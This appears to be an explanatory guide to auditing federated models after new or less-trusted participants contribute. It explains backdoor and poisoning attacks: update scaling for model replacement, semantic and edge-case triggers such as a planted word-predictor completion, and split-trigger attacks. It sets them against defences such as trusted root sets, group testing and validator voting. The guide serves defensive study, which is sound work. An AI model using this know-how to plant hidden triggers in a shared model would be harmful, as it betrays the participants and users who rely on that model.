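# Auditing a federated model after new or less-trusted participants have contributed to it

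## Federated training, new participants and planted behaviour

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant (a hospital, a phone, a company, a volunteer) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the change in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A central server combines the updates into a shared global model and sends it out again. The usual argument for the method comes from medicine. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems and are hard to bring together.

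The server's operators never inspect the data behind an update, so they learn what a newcomer has contributed mainly from how the model behaves afterwards. (A newcomer here is a participant that has just joined, or one whose data and conduct the operators have little reason to trust.) The model may have improved, or it may have shifted legitimately because the newcomer's patients or customers differ from everyone else's. The newcomer may also have planted a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular kind of input. A post-integration audit tests the global model after the newcomers' updates have gone into it, to try to establish which of these has happened.

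### One round of training

Fred Hutch (2026) describes an example of federated training from the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of four American cancer centres. Clemens Grassberger, a researcher at Fred Hutch, is building a model to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit most from early radiation. He settles the model's structure using Fred Hutch's own records, then sends the model, without the records, to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70 percent of its de-identified data, reserves the rest for testing, and returns the weights. A central location merges the weights and sends the new version back. One cycle of sending out, local training and merging is called a round.

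Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, write the merging step, federated averaging, as

G' = G + (λ/N) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

G is the global model at the start of the round and Lᵢ is the local model that participant i returns, so Lᵢ − G is that participant's update. N is the number of participants in the whole system. The sum covers only the n participants that the server picked for this round, usually a small random subset. The global learning rate, λ, sets how far the sum moves the model. When λ = N/n, G cancels out and G' is the plain average of the local models.

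Every update in this formula has the same weight. The original version of federated averaging gave more weight to participants with more data, but the server cannot check how much data anyone has, so a malicious participant could gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, uses equal weights for this reason.

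Participants whose updates are weighted equally can still have unequal influence, because the formula does not limit the size of an update. Suppose there are 100 participants, 10 of them take part in each round, and λ is 10, so that λ/N = 1/10. A single weight in the model is now 2.0, and an attacker wants it to be 3.0. An update of +1.0 would move it only to 2.1, but an update of +10.0 gives 2.0 + (1/10) × 10.0 = 3.0. The other nine updates also affect the result, but when training is nearly finished they point in different directions and largely cancel out.

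*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack under the name model replacement and started the literature on backdoors in federated systems. In its tests, which used a scaling factor of 100, one attacker selected in one round immediately raised an image classifier's accuracy on the planted task to almost 100 percent without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images. Training on poisoned data without scaling failed in the same single round. In a word-prediction task with some 80,000 participants, 8 compromised ones were enough to reach 50 percent accuracy on the planted task. The image result is a little weaker than it looks, because for each planted behaviour the testers made their 1,000 test images by rotating and cropping three held-back photographs.

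A server that limits the size of updates stops model replacement, in which one participant submits an update large enough to overwrite the shared model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model that anyone could help to train. Its training system rescales each contribution relative to the median size so that no single one can dominate. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than a slower attack, in which malicious participants submit poisoned updates over many rounds. The effect of a lone attacker's updates may fade as others continue training. An auditor who has confirmed that the server clips large updates has therefore ruled out model replacement, but not the slower attack.

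### What the server does not see

Federated learning exists to make use of differences between participants' data. Researchers call such data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed) or, more plainly, heterogeneous. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists differences in labels, features and quantity. For example, one hospital may see far more late-stage cancers than another, use a different scanner, or hold ten times as many records.

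Honest updates therefore vary widely, so the server has no narrow range of normal updates to compare a strange one with. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a server must by design accept local models that have low accuracy and differ greatly from the current global model, because it is meant to learn from unusual data. An odd update is thus weak evidence of an attack. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that attackers can use the skew to hide malicious updates.

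The degree of skew also affects how to interpret a published detection rate. Researchers often create skew artificially by dividing a standard dataset unevenly according to a parameter α, where a smaller α means a more uneven division. Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 across the papers they compared. A test that rarely raises a false alarm at 0.9 may raise many at 0.2. Their benchmark therefore includes naturally divided data, such as handwriting sorted by writer and Reddit posts sorted by user.

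Many systems further limit what the server can see by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the participants' updates. They do this because an individual update can leak information about the data that produced it. In the common design, pairs of participants agree on random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers make each update look like noise, but they cancel out when the server adds all the updates together.

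In the example above, a total of +10.0 could come from ten participants who each submitted +1.0, or from one who submitted +10.0 and nine who submitted almost nothing. The server receives the same total either way. Andreina and colleagues call this a severe security limitation, because participants can't be held accountable for what they contribute. The server cannot tell whether the sum contains a malicious update or trace who sent it. But anyone who has the global model produced from the sum can still test it.

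### Who the newcomers are

A new participant in a medical consortium is a known institution under contract. *Federated Learning*, a project page from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), describes a federated network whose membership has changed from year to year. After a pilot with two outside institutions, NCI and three cancer centres (the University of Hawaii, Moffitt and Wake Forest) tested the network's connections in 2025. In 2026 NCI is funding Moffitt and Wake Forest again, along with two centres that were not in the 2025 test, the Medical University of South Carolina and the University of Texas in Houston. The four are to combine LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a large model without retraining all of it, for the medical model MedGemma. The aim is to match cancer patients with clinical trials. The members have been working on agreements on the consortium's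 rules, and NCI wants to expand the network.

A hospital in such a group seems much more likely to have a compromised computer or a systematic error in its labels than to be malicious. An update from a hospital with either problem goes into the formula like any other.

When the participants are phones, nobody vets their owners. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports on an English language model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, with cohorts of 6,500 devices and a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each arm. In a plain average over 6,500 devices, one unscaled update would have a weight of only 1/6,500, but with this many devices it is impossible to guarantee that every contributor is honest.

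Anonymous volunteers are the extreme case. At least 70 distinct participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and each merge included 16.9 of them on average. Lidin and colleagues filtered out the rest with a scoring system that checks, on small samples of data, whether a submission improves the model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe Pluralis-8B, which 330 volunteer machines trained over 40 days, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Volunteers in both projects lend computing power and train on public text, so neither project is federated learning in the strict sense. Both are still relevant because strangers' updates enter a shared model and participants turn over much faster than in a hospital consortium.

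### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature chosen by the attacker. That feature is the trigger. The formal definition in *BaFFLe* has two parts. The attacker picks a target label y* and a set X* of trigger inputs, and wants a model f such that

f(x) = y* for every x in X*, and f(x) is the correct label for every other x.

The second condition makes backdoors hard to find. A model that meets it perfectly scores as well as a clean one on any test set without trigger inputs. Real backdoors do lower the score, but often only slightly. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten at once in a word predictor, accuracy on the main task dropped by less than 1 percent.

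To measure how well the first condition holds, take a finite sample S of trigger inputs and count:

attack success rate = (number of x in S with f(x) = y*) / (number of x in S)

If the model labels 900 of 1,000 images with the trigger as "bird", the rate is 90 percent. (*BaFFLe* calls the same quantity backdoor accuracy.) The rate needs a baseline because some images may already belong to the target class. In one of the tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a failed attack still scored 10 percent because a tenth of the images really were birds. A worse problem for an auditor is that only the attacker knows X*. Researchers can report attack success rates because they planted the backdoor themselves, but an auditor can't compute the rate for a model from the field unless someone first finds or guesses the trigger.

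The difficulty depends on the kind of trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers from semantic ones. An artificial trigger is a mark the attacker adds to the input, such as a white square in the corner of a picture. The attacker has to act both during training and when the model is in use, and ordinary test data will almost never contain the mark.

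Semantic triggers are features that occur naturally in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a classifier label green cars as birds, and a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". No one needs to tamper with the input, so a user can set off the behaviour unknowingly. An auditor's test data may contain semantic triggers, but usually too few to noticeably affect overall accuracy. The researchers found 30 green cars in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. If a model got all 30 wrong in a test set of 50,000 images, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 percentage points.

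*Attack of the Tails* (2020) extended this work with edge-case backdoors, which use genuine but rare inputs from the tail of the distribution. Honest participants have few or no such examples, so their training does little to correct the behaviour and their test data do little to expose it. The older experiments may reflect the same effect. In them, a backdoor tied to cars in front of striped walls worked better than one tied to green cars, which the experimenters attributed to green cars being closer to everyone else's data.

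Several attackers can also share one trigger. In the distributed-pattern attacks that Dao and colleagues include in their benchmark, each malicious participant trains on a fragment of a pattern, and the complete pattern later activates the behaviour. Splitting the pattern makes each update less conspicuous to someone who inspects updates one by one, but it doesn't make the behaviour harder to find by testing the merged model, which combines the fragments.

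Plain label flipping is often mentioned alongside backdoors, but it is not a backdoor under the definition above. A participant who labels every cat in its data as a dog has set no trigger, and the resulting errors occur on ordinary pictures of cats. A test that counts errors separately for each class has a fair chance of finding them. An audit's success at detecting label flipping is therefore no evidence that it can find a backdoor.

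### Where the audit stands

*FAROS* (2026), which proposes its own defence, sorts existing defences by when they act. The server can discard suspicious updates before combining the rest. It can combine updates by a rule that limits the influence of any one of them, such as taking a median instead of an average. The operator can also examine and repair the global model after the updates are combined, which is when the post-integration audit takes place.

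Screening requires access to individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation withholds, and differences between participants' data make malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones. Robust combining can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the 2018 experiments, a word predictor reached 19.3 percent accuracy with averaging and 16.2 percent with a median. Both approaches can also be defeated. Fenaux and colleagues attacked 13 existing defences, some of which act on the merged model, and broke all of them with at most four malicious participants out of 20, in some cases with one. They deliberately made a severe assumption, that the attacker knew the server's method and every honest update in advance. One participant in 20 is also a far larger share than one phone among thousands, though in a consortium of 20 hospitals it takes only one bad member. Their own combination of early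 and late defences held in every setting they tried, but it requires the server to hold a small set of clean data.

Testing the merged model requires only the model and test data, so it works alongside secure aggregation. Participants can also run the tests themselves and vote on the result, as in *BaFFLe*. By the time of the audit, the update is already in the model, so a finding is useful only if the operator can go back to an earlier version. The finding also does not by itself identify who was responsible. Researchers disagree about whether the server should have clean test data. Fenaux and colleagues think it can reasonably obtain a small set from public sources or from users who volunteer it, while Dao and colleagues give the server none because, they argue, holding clean data there contradicts the privacy that federated learning promises.

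An auditor has to decide what to test, how to interpret any change, and when to test again. Choosing tests is hard because the trigger is unknown and ordinary accuracy can look perfect. Changes can also have harmless causes. For example, a new hospital with different patients should change the model, and Boutros warns that federated training can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy even without an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that participants keep updating federated models throughout deployment, so a clean result applies only to the version tested. Pluralis-8B had 669 arrivals in 40 days, so an operator who audited after each one would have run about 17 audits a day.

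## What to prepare before new participants' updates are merged

Before the merge, the operator has to choose the reference models (those the auditor will compare the new one with), the test data and the questions for the newcomer. If the merged model labels 91 percent of test images correctly, the auditor can't interpret that figure without knowing what the model scored before the newcomer joined, or what it would have scored without the newcomer. These comparisons may be impossible to set up after the merge, because an operator who has overwritten the old model can't test it again, and under secure aggregation nobody can later take one participant's update out of the sum.

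### Three models to compare with

The simplest reference is the last accepted version. The operator saves a copy before merging the round's updates, then runs the same tests on both models and restores the copy if the new one fails. In Andreina and colleagues' scheme, participants called validators test the new model on their own data, and the server goes back to the previous model if enough of them object. Storing old versions takes few resources, but sending them to validators takes more. Each validator had to download about 200 MB for a history of 20 models of about 10 MB each, though the researchers estimate that compression could cut this to 20 MB.

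This comparison can't reveal anything already in the old version. Andreina and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors early in training, before they switched detection on. In their image task, the backdoors faded within about a round because the model was still immature, so an operator whose model is nearly finished can't count on this. The comparison also doesn't separate the newcomers' effect from that of everyone else who trained in the same round.

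A parallel model separates the two. The operator starts from the same global model G and merges only the established participants' updates. If the factor λ/N in the averaging formula stays the same, the merged model and the parallel model differ after one round by exactly

(λ/N) × (sum of the newcomers' updates).

When the server can see individual updates, building a parallel model without the newcomers' updates takes one extra addition for one round. Over several rounds it takes much more work, because the two models drift apart and the established participants have to train both. Under secure aggregation, the established participants' updates must also be summed separately. Subtracting that sum from the total reveals the newcomers' sum, which is an individual update if there is only one newcomer. Newcomers should therefore join in batches if the operator wants a parallel model and has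 promised to keep updates private.

Comparing the main model with the parallel one won't reveal a backdoor from an established participant, because both models contain it. A difference between the two can also have a harmless cause. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published equivalent, an "oracle" run that left out exactly the participants made malicious for the experiment. On a collection of skin-lesion images, the paper's detection method sometimes produced a better model than the oracle, because it also removed honest participants with very unusual data. An improvement when a participant is left out is therefore weak evidence against that participant, and establishing the cause takes further tests.

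The third option is a trial merge, a complete merge that the operator tests before any user receives it. If it passes, it becomes the accepted version and the reference for the next audit. The trial delays release, and a trial of one round may be too short to show a slow attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, planted a backdoor through poisoned training data alone. Even when all ten participants were malicious, its attack success rate reached 50 percent only in round 38. A trial of many rounds would catch more, but the participants, including the newcomers, must receive the trial model to train it.

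### What the auditor can see

The auditor's access determines which of these references are available. Ordinary secure aggregation belongs in the middle row of the table, with all participants in a single group.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Whom a finding can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Individual updates | Build all three reference models; compare each update with trusted data or with the same participant's earlier updates; remove one update and merge again | A single participant |
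| Group sums only | Use the last accepted version and a trial merge; build a parallel model if the newcomers have a separate sum; test each group's combined model | A group, or likely individuals if the groups overlap |
| Answers from the finished model only | Send the same inputs to the old and new versions and compare the answers | Nobody |

An outside auditor in the last row depends on the operator to keep the old version running. If the operator won't do this, the auditor can run a fixed set of inputs through the old model before the merge and save its outputs.

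Even full access helps less with newcomers than with other participants. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares each participant's submission with the last global model and with that participant's previous submission. A sudden change of direction triggers a stricter check. A newcomer has no previous submission, so only the comparison with the global model remains, and honest newcomers with unusual data may do badly on it. The server also produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the check as described, which is useful to anyone judging an audit later. Participants can verify this proof without seeing each other's models.

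### Finding suspects from group sums

Xhemrishi and colleagues based *FedGT* on medical group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples from many people to run fewer tests. For example, with five participants, the groups might be {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. The server sees only each group's combined model. If only the first group's model performs badly, participant 2 is probably innocent, because it is also in the second group, and the suspects are 1 and 4. If both models perform badly and there is only one attacker, it must be participant 2.

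The main experiments used 15 participants in eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's model on 100 clean images and examined the weights of its final layer. It then clustered the groups by these two measures, treated the best-scoring cluster as clean and worked out which participants most likely explained the rest. The groups are chosen so that adding or subtracting the eight group sums cannot isolate fewer than four participants. One test round requires 32 group memberships instead of 15 submissions, which about doubles the usual communication. The design allows for up to five attackers. With more, there is a greater than 20 percent chance that every group contains an attacker, which would leave the server without a clean group for comparison.

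In the targeted attacks, malicious participants relabelled one class as another, such as horses as deer. The test misclassified 5.4 percent of groups on handwritten digits, 9.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 19.5 percent on the skin-lesion images, where participants' data differed most. Xhemrishi and colleagues tried two rules for identifying malicious participants from the group results. With five attackers on CIFAR-10 and no defence, the model classified nearly 40 percent of horses as deer. The more cautious rule reduced this to 18.3 percent and the stricter one to 5.3 percent.

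Both rules make enough mistakes that an operator shouldn't expel anyone based on their results alone. The reported error rate is the average of a missed-attacker rate and a false alarm rate, each calculated over all 15 participants. On CIFAR-10 it was 8.8 percent for the cautious rule and 13.8 percent for the stricter one. By that definition, the cautious rule misclassified between two and three participants, and the stricter rule about four.

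The tests also favoured the method, because the server measured accuracy on the class under attack. *FedGT* suggests that an operator could monitor every class. But none of the attacks used a trigger, and a group model with a triggered backdoor could still do well on all 100 clean images. *FedGT* is therefore better evidence that the method can find mislabelled data in a consortium of hospitals than that it can find backdoors. The method also doesn't scale to thousands of phones, because the work of identifying suspects grows exponentially with the number of groups.

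### Trusted test data

*FedGT*'s 100 clean images are what researchers call a root set, a small collection of examples whose labels the operator trusts. The term comes from *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a defence that uses such a set to decide how much weight each update gets. An earlier defence used one to discard suspicious updates altogether. Cao and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 examples by hand. The operator of a digit recogniser could pay people to label digits, and Google had employees type the text for its phone keyboard.

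In each round of FLTrust, the server trains a copy of the global model on the root set and obtains its own update, g₀. It then gives each participant's update gᵢ a trust score:

trust scoreᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ so that nobody gains influence by submitting a large one. It then averages the updates, weighted by their scores. On CIFAR-10, when a fifth of the participants were malicious, a backdoor succeeded on 100 percent of trigger inputs under plain averaging and on 2 percent under FLTrust.

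Cao and colleagues kept the root examples out of the participants' data, and an auditor should keep any test set out of it too. Models tend to do better on examples they have trained on, so overlap can hide damage. It also lets a participant fit its update to the test. Perifanis and Pavlidis report that their starting model had already trained on 79.8 percent of the images they later used for evaluation, which they warn may have made some of those images harder to flip. For similar reasons, it is sensible to keep the examples used to screen updates separate from those used to audit the merged model, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did.

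A root set that doesn't resemble the participants' data can harm the model's accuracy. When Cao and colleagues drew 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 root set from one class, the error rate without an attack stayed at 18 percent. At 80 percent from one class, it rose to 90 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. An audit report that left out ordinary accuracy would make this model look excellent, because the backdoor's success rate in that setting was 0 percent.

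Real differences between participants can have a similar effect. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) trained a model on wildlife-camera pictures from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. Under an attack meant to ruin the whole model, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.430. With a separate root set for each region, it fell only from 0.646 to 0.603. Plain averaging did better than both, with or without the attack, so the experiment gives little support for root sets of any kind. Separate sets also multiply the work of collecting data. When the researchers divided 100 images of digits among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without an attack dropped from 0.963 to 0.788.

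An operator that can't hold clean data may have a third party keep it. *FL-OA* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the third party keeps this root set and audits jointly with the server, but notes that in practice such a set still differs from the participants' data. Small impurities may matter less than poor coverage. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that its method was about as accurate with 5 percent of the root set corrupted as FLTrust was with a clean set. Even a clean root set won't contain an unknown backdoor trigger, so good results on it are weak evidence that the model has no backdoors.

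### Why screening does not replace the audit

The experiments in *Federated Art Chase*, which Perifanis and Pavlidis prepared for a summer school in October 2026, show what can get past a screen when conditions favour the server. Ten participants trained only the final layer of a model that recognises simple sketches. The malicious ones added a small white pattern to a fifth of their drawings and labelled those drawings "donut". The server had 1,000 clean drawings left over from the model's original training, ten times as many as FLTrust normally uses.

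Across the backdoor and a label-flipping attack, honest participants received average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and malicious ones received lower scores of 0.16 to 0.29. However, every participant had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Most of a malicious participant's drawings were clean, so its update mostly agreed with the server's.

A low score only reduces a participant's weight. With three malicious participants at about 0.22 and seven honest ones at about 0.42, the malicious share is

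(3 × 0.22) / (3 × 0.22 + 7 × 0.42) ≈ 18 percent,

compared with 34 percent under ordinary averaging, where these three counted for more because they held more data. After 50 rounds the backdoor worked on 1.8 percent of trigger inputs, against 21.9 percent without FLTrust. With five malicious participants it worked on 4.0 percent, against 31.3 percent, and the rate was still climbing, from 3.0 percent ten rounds earlier. Without an attack, the model called about 0.5 percent of the same inputs donuts.

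FLTrust clearly helped, but the poisoned updates still entered the model and barely changed its ordinary accuracy, which fell by at most 0.8 percentage points even without FLTrust. The test also favoured the defence, since the root set came from the same source as the evaluation images and the attackers did not try to avoid detection. Each setting was run only once, so small differences mean little. An operator who screens updates this way can reasonably expect any backdoor to be weaker, but still has to test the merged model for one.

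### What to ask a newcomer

The operator should ask the newcomer to describe briefly where its data come from, who labelled them and how many examples it has of each class. Absolute numbers matter because a participant's influence over a class depends on its share of that class's examples. In a label-flipping test by Perifanis and Pavlidis, three participants with 64 percent of all circle drawings caused the model to misclassify 12.6 percent of circles as donuts, while five participants with 21 percent of the circles had no measurable effect.

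The label mix also helps predict what an honest update will do. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, show that the gradient a participant computes, which determines its update, is roughly

gradientᵢ ≈ Σ pᵢᶜ μᶜ

Here pᵢᶜ is the share of class c in participant i's data, and μᶜ is the average gradient for that class across all participants. If 70 percent of a new hospital's cases are late-stage cancers, its gradient should be about 0.7 times the late-stage average plus 0.3 times the average for the rest. The approximation requires enough examples of each class, and those examples must look similar across participants. They won't if a hospital uses a different scanner, which is a reason to ask about equipment as well.

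Newcomers can lie when they declare their label mix, and an honest declaration reveals some private information. Erbani and colleagues found that false declarations had limited influence on their own training method, but that doesn't make a declaration reliable evidence in an audit. An operator with access to individual updates can check it to some extent. In a favourable setting, with one training step on five drawings, Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered every label present from a single update. From the combined update of five or more participants, they did no better than guessing. Because such a check intrudes on the newcomer's data, the newcomer should agree to it first.

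The operator also needs test cases that resemble the newcomer's data. The newcomer can provide a sample that it keeps out of training or, if the data can't leave the building, agree to run the auditor's tests itself. Testing on participants' own data can reduce false alarms. When only the server tested CIFAR-10 models, Andreina and colleagues saw false alarm rates of 11 to 19 percent with histories of 10 or 20 models, compared with at most 4 percent when participants did the testing. But a malicious newcomer can supply a clean sample or report a false result. The operator can use the sample to check whether the model now works for the newcomer's patients, but not to rule out that the newcomer planted a backdoor. Nor should the newcomer's own test result decide whether its update stays.

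Before the merge, the operator and the newcomer should write down which classes they expect to improve, which may get slightly worse, and by roughly how much. A hospital with many late-stage cases might predict fewer missed late-stage cancers and slightly worse performance on rare early ones. If the merged model starts to confuse two conditions that the hospital says it never treats, the auditor has a specific change to investigate.

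## Testing the merged model on ordinary inputs

After the updates are merged, the auditor first tests the model on ordinary inputs, such as photographs or X-rays without a known trigger. These tests show whether the model still works for the people who rely on it. They may also reveal a backdoor, because planting one sometimes changes the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

### Errors in each class

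For every class, the auditor needs to count how many of its items the model missed and how many items from other classes the model wrongly assigned to it. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten classes. The last accepted model missed 5 cars and labelled 4 other objects as birds. The merged model misses 20 cars and labels 19 other objects as birds. If both increases come from the same 15 cars now being labelled as birds, and the other results are unchanged, overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points, but the error rate for cars has risen from 5 to 20 percent.

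Auditors who count only the missed items in each class can overlook a change that affects many classes slightly. If the merged model labels two more photographs from each of the nine other classes as birds, no class's error rate rises by more than 2 points, but the number of photographs wrongly labeled as birds rises by 18.

### Errors in each group of participants

A model can also fail one group of participants even when its overall score is excellent and nobody has attacked it. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained a model to flag abnormal behaviour in records from networked devices. Eight participants held data from industrial and general-purpose devices, and two held data from medical devices. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on all the data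 in one place.

Both models had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.995. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal record a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. But the federated model's recall, the share of abnormal records it flagged, was only 0.530, compared with 0.993 for the other model. The federated model missed 7,246 abnormal records, while the other model missed 101.

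The two results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the model flags a record only if its score is above 0.5. A model that gave every abnormal record a score of 0.4 and every normal one 0.1 would have a perfect AUC but flag no records.

| Test records | Recall, trained in one place | Recall, federated | Calibration error, trained in one place | Calibration error, federated |
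|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.993 | 0.530 | 0.008 | 0.312 |
| Industrial and general-purpose devices | 0.992 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| Medical devices | 0.995 | 0.290 | 0.014 | 0.657 |

Overall recall was 0.530, but the failure was uneven, with medical devices accounting for 6,753 of the 7,246 missed records. Recall on medical devices also depended on when the model was tested. It was 1.000 after the fourth round of training, 0.003 after the nineteenth and 0.290 after the twentieth, when training stopped.

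The medical figures come from an extreme case, because 95 percent of the test records were abnormal. Other systems may see much smaller drops, but a drop can happen wherever a model has a fixed threshold and participants' data differ. The paper also gives different counts of records per participant in its data description and its results.

Comparing the merged model with a reference won't reveal a failure that both share. One participant, with data from Linux computers, had only about 17 abnormal records in its test set, and both models missed about 12. The auditor should therefore set a minimum acceptable result for each group, as well as a limit on how far that result may fall below the reference. Similarly, *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which participants exchange updates without a server, reports the lowest accuracy of any honest participant alongside the average, and the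 highest attack success rate instead of the average.

### Calibration and costly mistakes

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 70 percent of the records it gives a 70 percent chance of being abnormal should be abnormal. To calculate the calibration error in the table, the researchers sorted predictions into ten bins by probability and averaged the gap between predicted and actual frequency. The federated model's average gap on medical devices was about 66 percentage points.

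Checking calibration helps an auditor tell a badly placed threshold from a model that can no longer recognise abnormal records. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve relating the model's scores to the outcomes. Recall on medical devices rose from 0.290 to 0.990, and they conclude that poor calibration caused much of the loss in recall.

Recall alone overstates the success of the repair. On medical devices, the repaired model's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of abnormal and normal records it gets right, was only 0.607. Since its recall was 0.990, it correctly cleared only about 22 percent of normal records and flagged the rest. Its precision, the share of flagged records that were abnormal, was 0.961, but flagging every record from these devices would have given 0.951. An auditor should therefore report false alarms alongside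 recall, especially when one class is much larger than the other.

Some errors are serious enough to need their own test set. If one patient in 200 has a dangerous condition, and the merged model misses 60 percent of these cases instead of 10 percent, overall error rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. The people who use the model should name such cases before the audit and say how many misses they would accept.

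### How many test inputs are enough

The number of inputs determines how small a change the auditor can detect. To compare an old error rate p₁ with a new one p₂, each model needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

inputs, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 gives a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there is none. The value 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of this size. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, n is about 435.

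Running the same inputs through both the old and new models often reduces the number of inputs needed, because the auditor can ignore those that both models get right or both get wrong. If the new model gets 6 percent of inputs newly wrong and 1 percent newly right, the error rate rises by 5 points, and about 220 inputs are enough to detect the increase.

These numbers apply to each class separately, so a test of ten classes at 435 inputs each needs 4,350 inputs. Counting errors in both directions for each class requires 20 comparisons. At the 5 percent level, one of these will on average raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed. Using a 0.25 percent level for each comparison keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5 percent, but raises the number of inputs needed per class from 435 to about 830. Repeating the audit over many rounds further increases the chance of a false alarm.

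For rare and costly cases, the auditor may want to show that failures are uncommon instead of comparing two rates. If a model passes all n tests, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. With 300 inputs and no failures, the limit is about 1 percent. With only 30 inputs, which is the number of green cars in CIFAR-10, it is nearly 10 percent. The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test, so it doesn't cover inputs with a trigger.

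### Letting participants run the tests

The server often lacks enough suitable test data. The participants have plenty and can test the model without sharing their data, but the server can't check the results they report. This is a particular problem when those results affect how much weight each update gets. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) considers drones whose updates are weighted in proportion to the accuracy they report. A drone can gain influence by exaggerating its accuracy, so the paper's method evaluates the submitted models on data held by the coordinator.

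BaFFLe, the design by Andreina and colleagues that earlier sections mentioned, relies on a vote instead. After merging a round's updates, the server picks validators at random and sends them the new model along with a history of accepted ones. Each validator runs all these models on its own data. For every pair of consecutive models and every class y, it calculates two differences:

missed items of y: (share missed by the older model) − (share missed by the newer model)

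items wrongly put in y: (share misplaced by the older model) − (share misplaced by the newer model)

With ten classes, this gives a list of 20 numbers, called an error-variation vector. A validator with the 1,000 photographs from the earlier example would record 0.005 − 0.020 = −0.015 for missed cars and 0.004 − 0.019 = −0.015 for false birds.

Both shares are fractions of the validator's whole dataset, not of the class. A class with 5 examples among 1,000 can therefore change an entry by at most 0.005, even if the model goes from getting all 5 right to getting all 5 wrong. An auditor who cares about rare classes has to check them separately.

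The validator next checks whether the newest vector is unusual compared with the earlier ones. It needs several earlier vectors to see how much the errors normally vary from round to round, which a comparison with only the last accepted model wouldn't show. BaFFLe uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point's neighbours with the density around the point itself. The factor is about 1 for a point inside a cluster. If the newest vector lies about 6 units from its nearest neighbours, and they lie about 2 units from theirs, the factor is about 3.

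The calculation uses the nearest half of the earlier vectors. If the model's factor is higher than the average for the most recent accepted models (the last five, when the history contains 20), the validator votes to reject it. If enough validators vote to reject the model, the server restores the previous one. Validators that don't respond count as accepting.

A single validator usually has too little data to detect a modest change. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each participant held roughly 450 to 500 images. That is about 45 to 50 per class, far below the 435 per class calculated above. Ten validators together have about enough, but a yes-or-no vote discards most of the information in their data. An operator could instead ask them for error counts by class and add these up using secure aggregation. A dishonest validator could submit false counts, so the operator would need to limit how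 many examples each one can report.

### Setting the quorum

The quorum, q, is the number of votes needed to reject a model. Suppose there are n validators, m of them malicious, and a share e of the honest ones judge the model wrongly. If the model is clean, all m malicious validators may vote to reject it, along with e(n − m) honest ones who are mistaken. The quorum has to be larger than this total. If the model contains a backdoor, only the (1 − e)(n − m) honest validators who judge correctly can be relied on to reject it, so the quorum can't be larger than that. Therefore

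m + e(n − m) < q ≤ (1 − e)(n − m).

With ten validators, two of them malicious and a quarter of the honest ones mistaken, the condition becomes 4 < q ≤ 6, so the quorum can be 5 or 6. With three malicious validators, the quorum must be 5, and with four, no quorum works. If half the honest validators are mistaken, no quorum works even when none of the validators are malicious.

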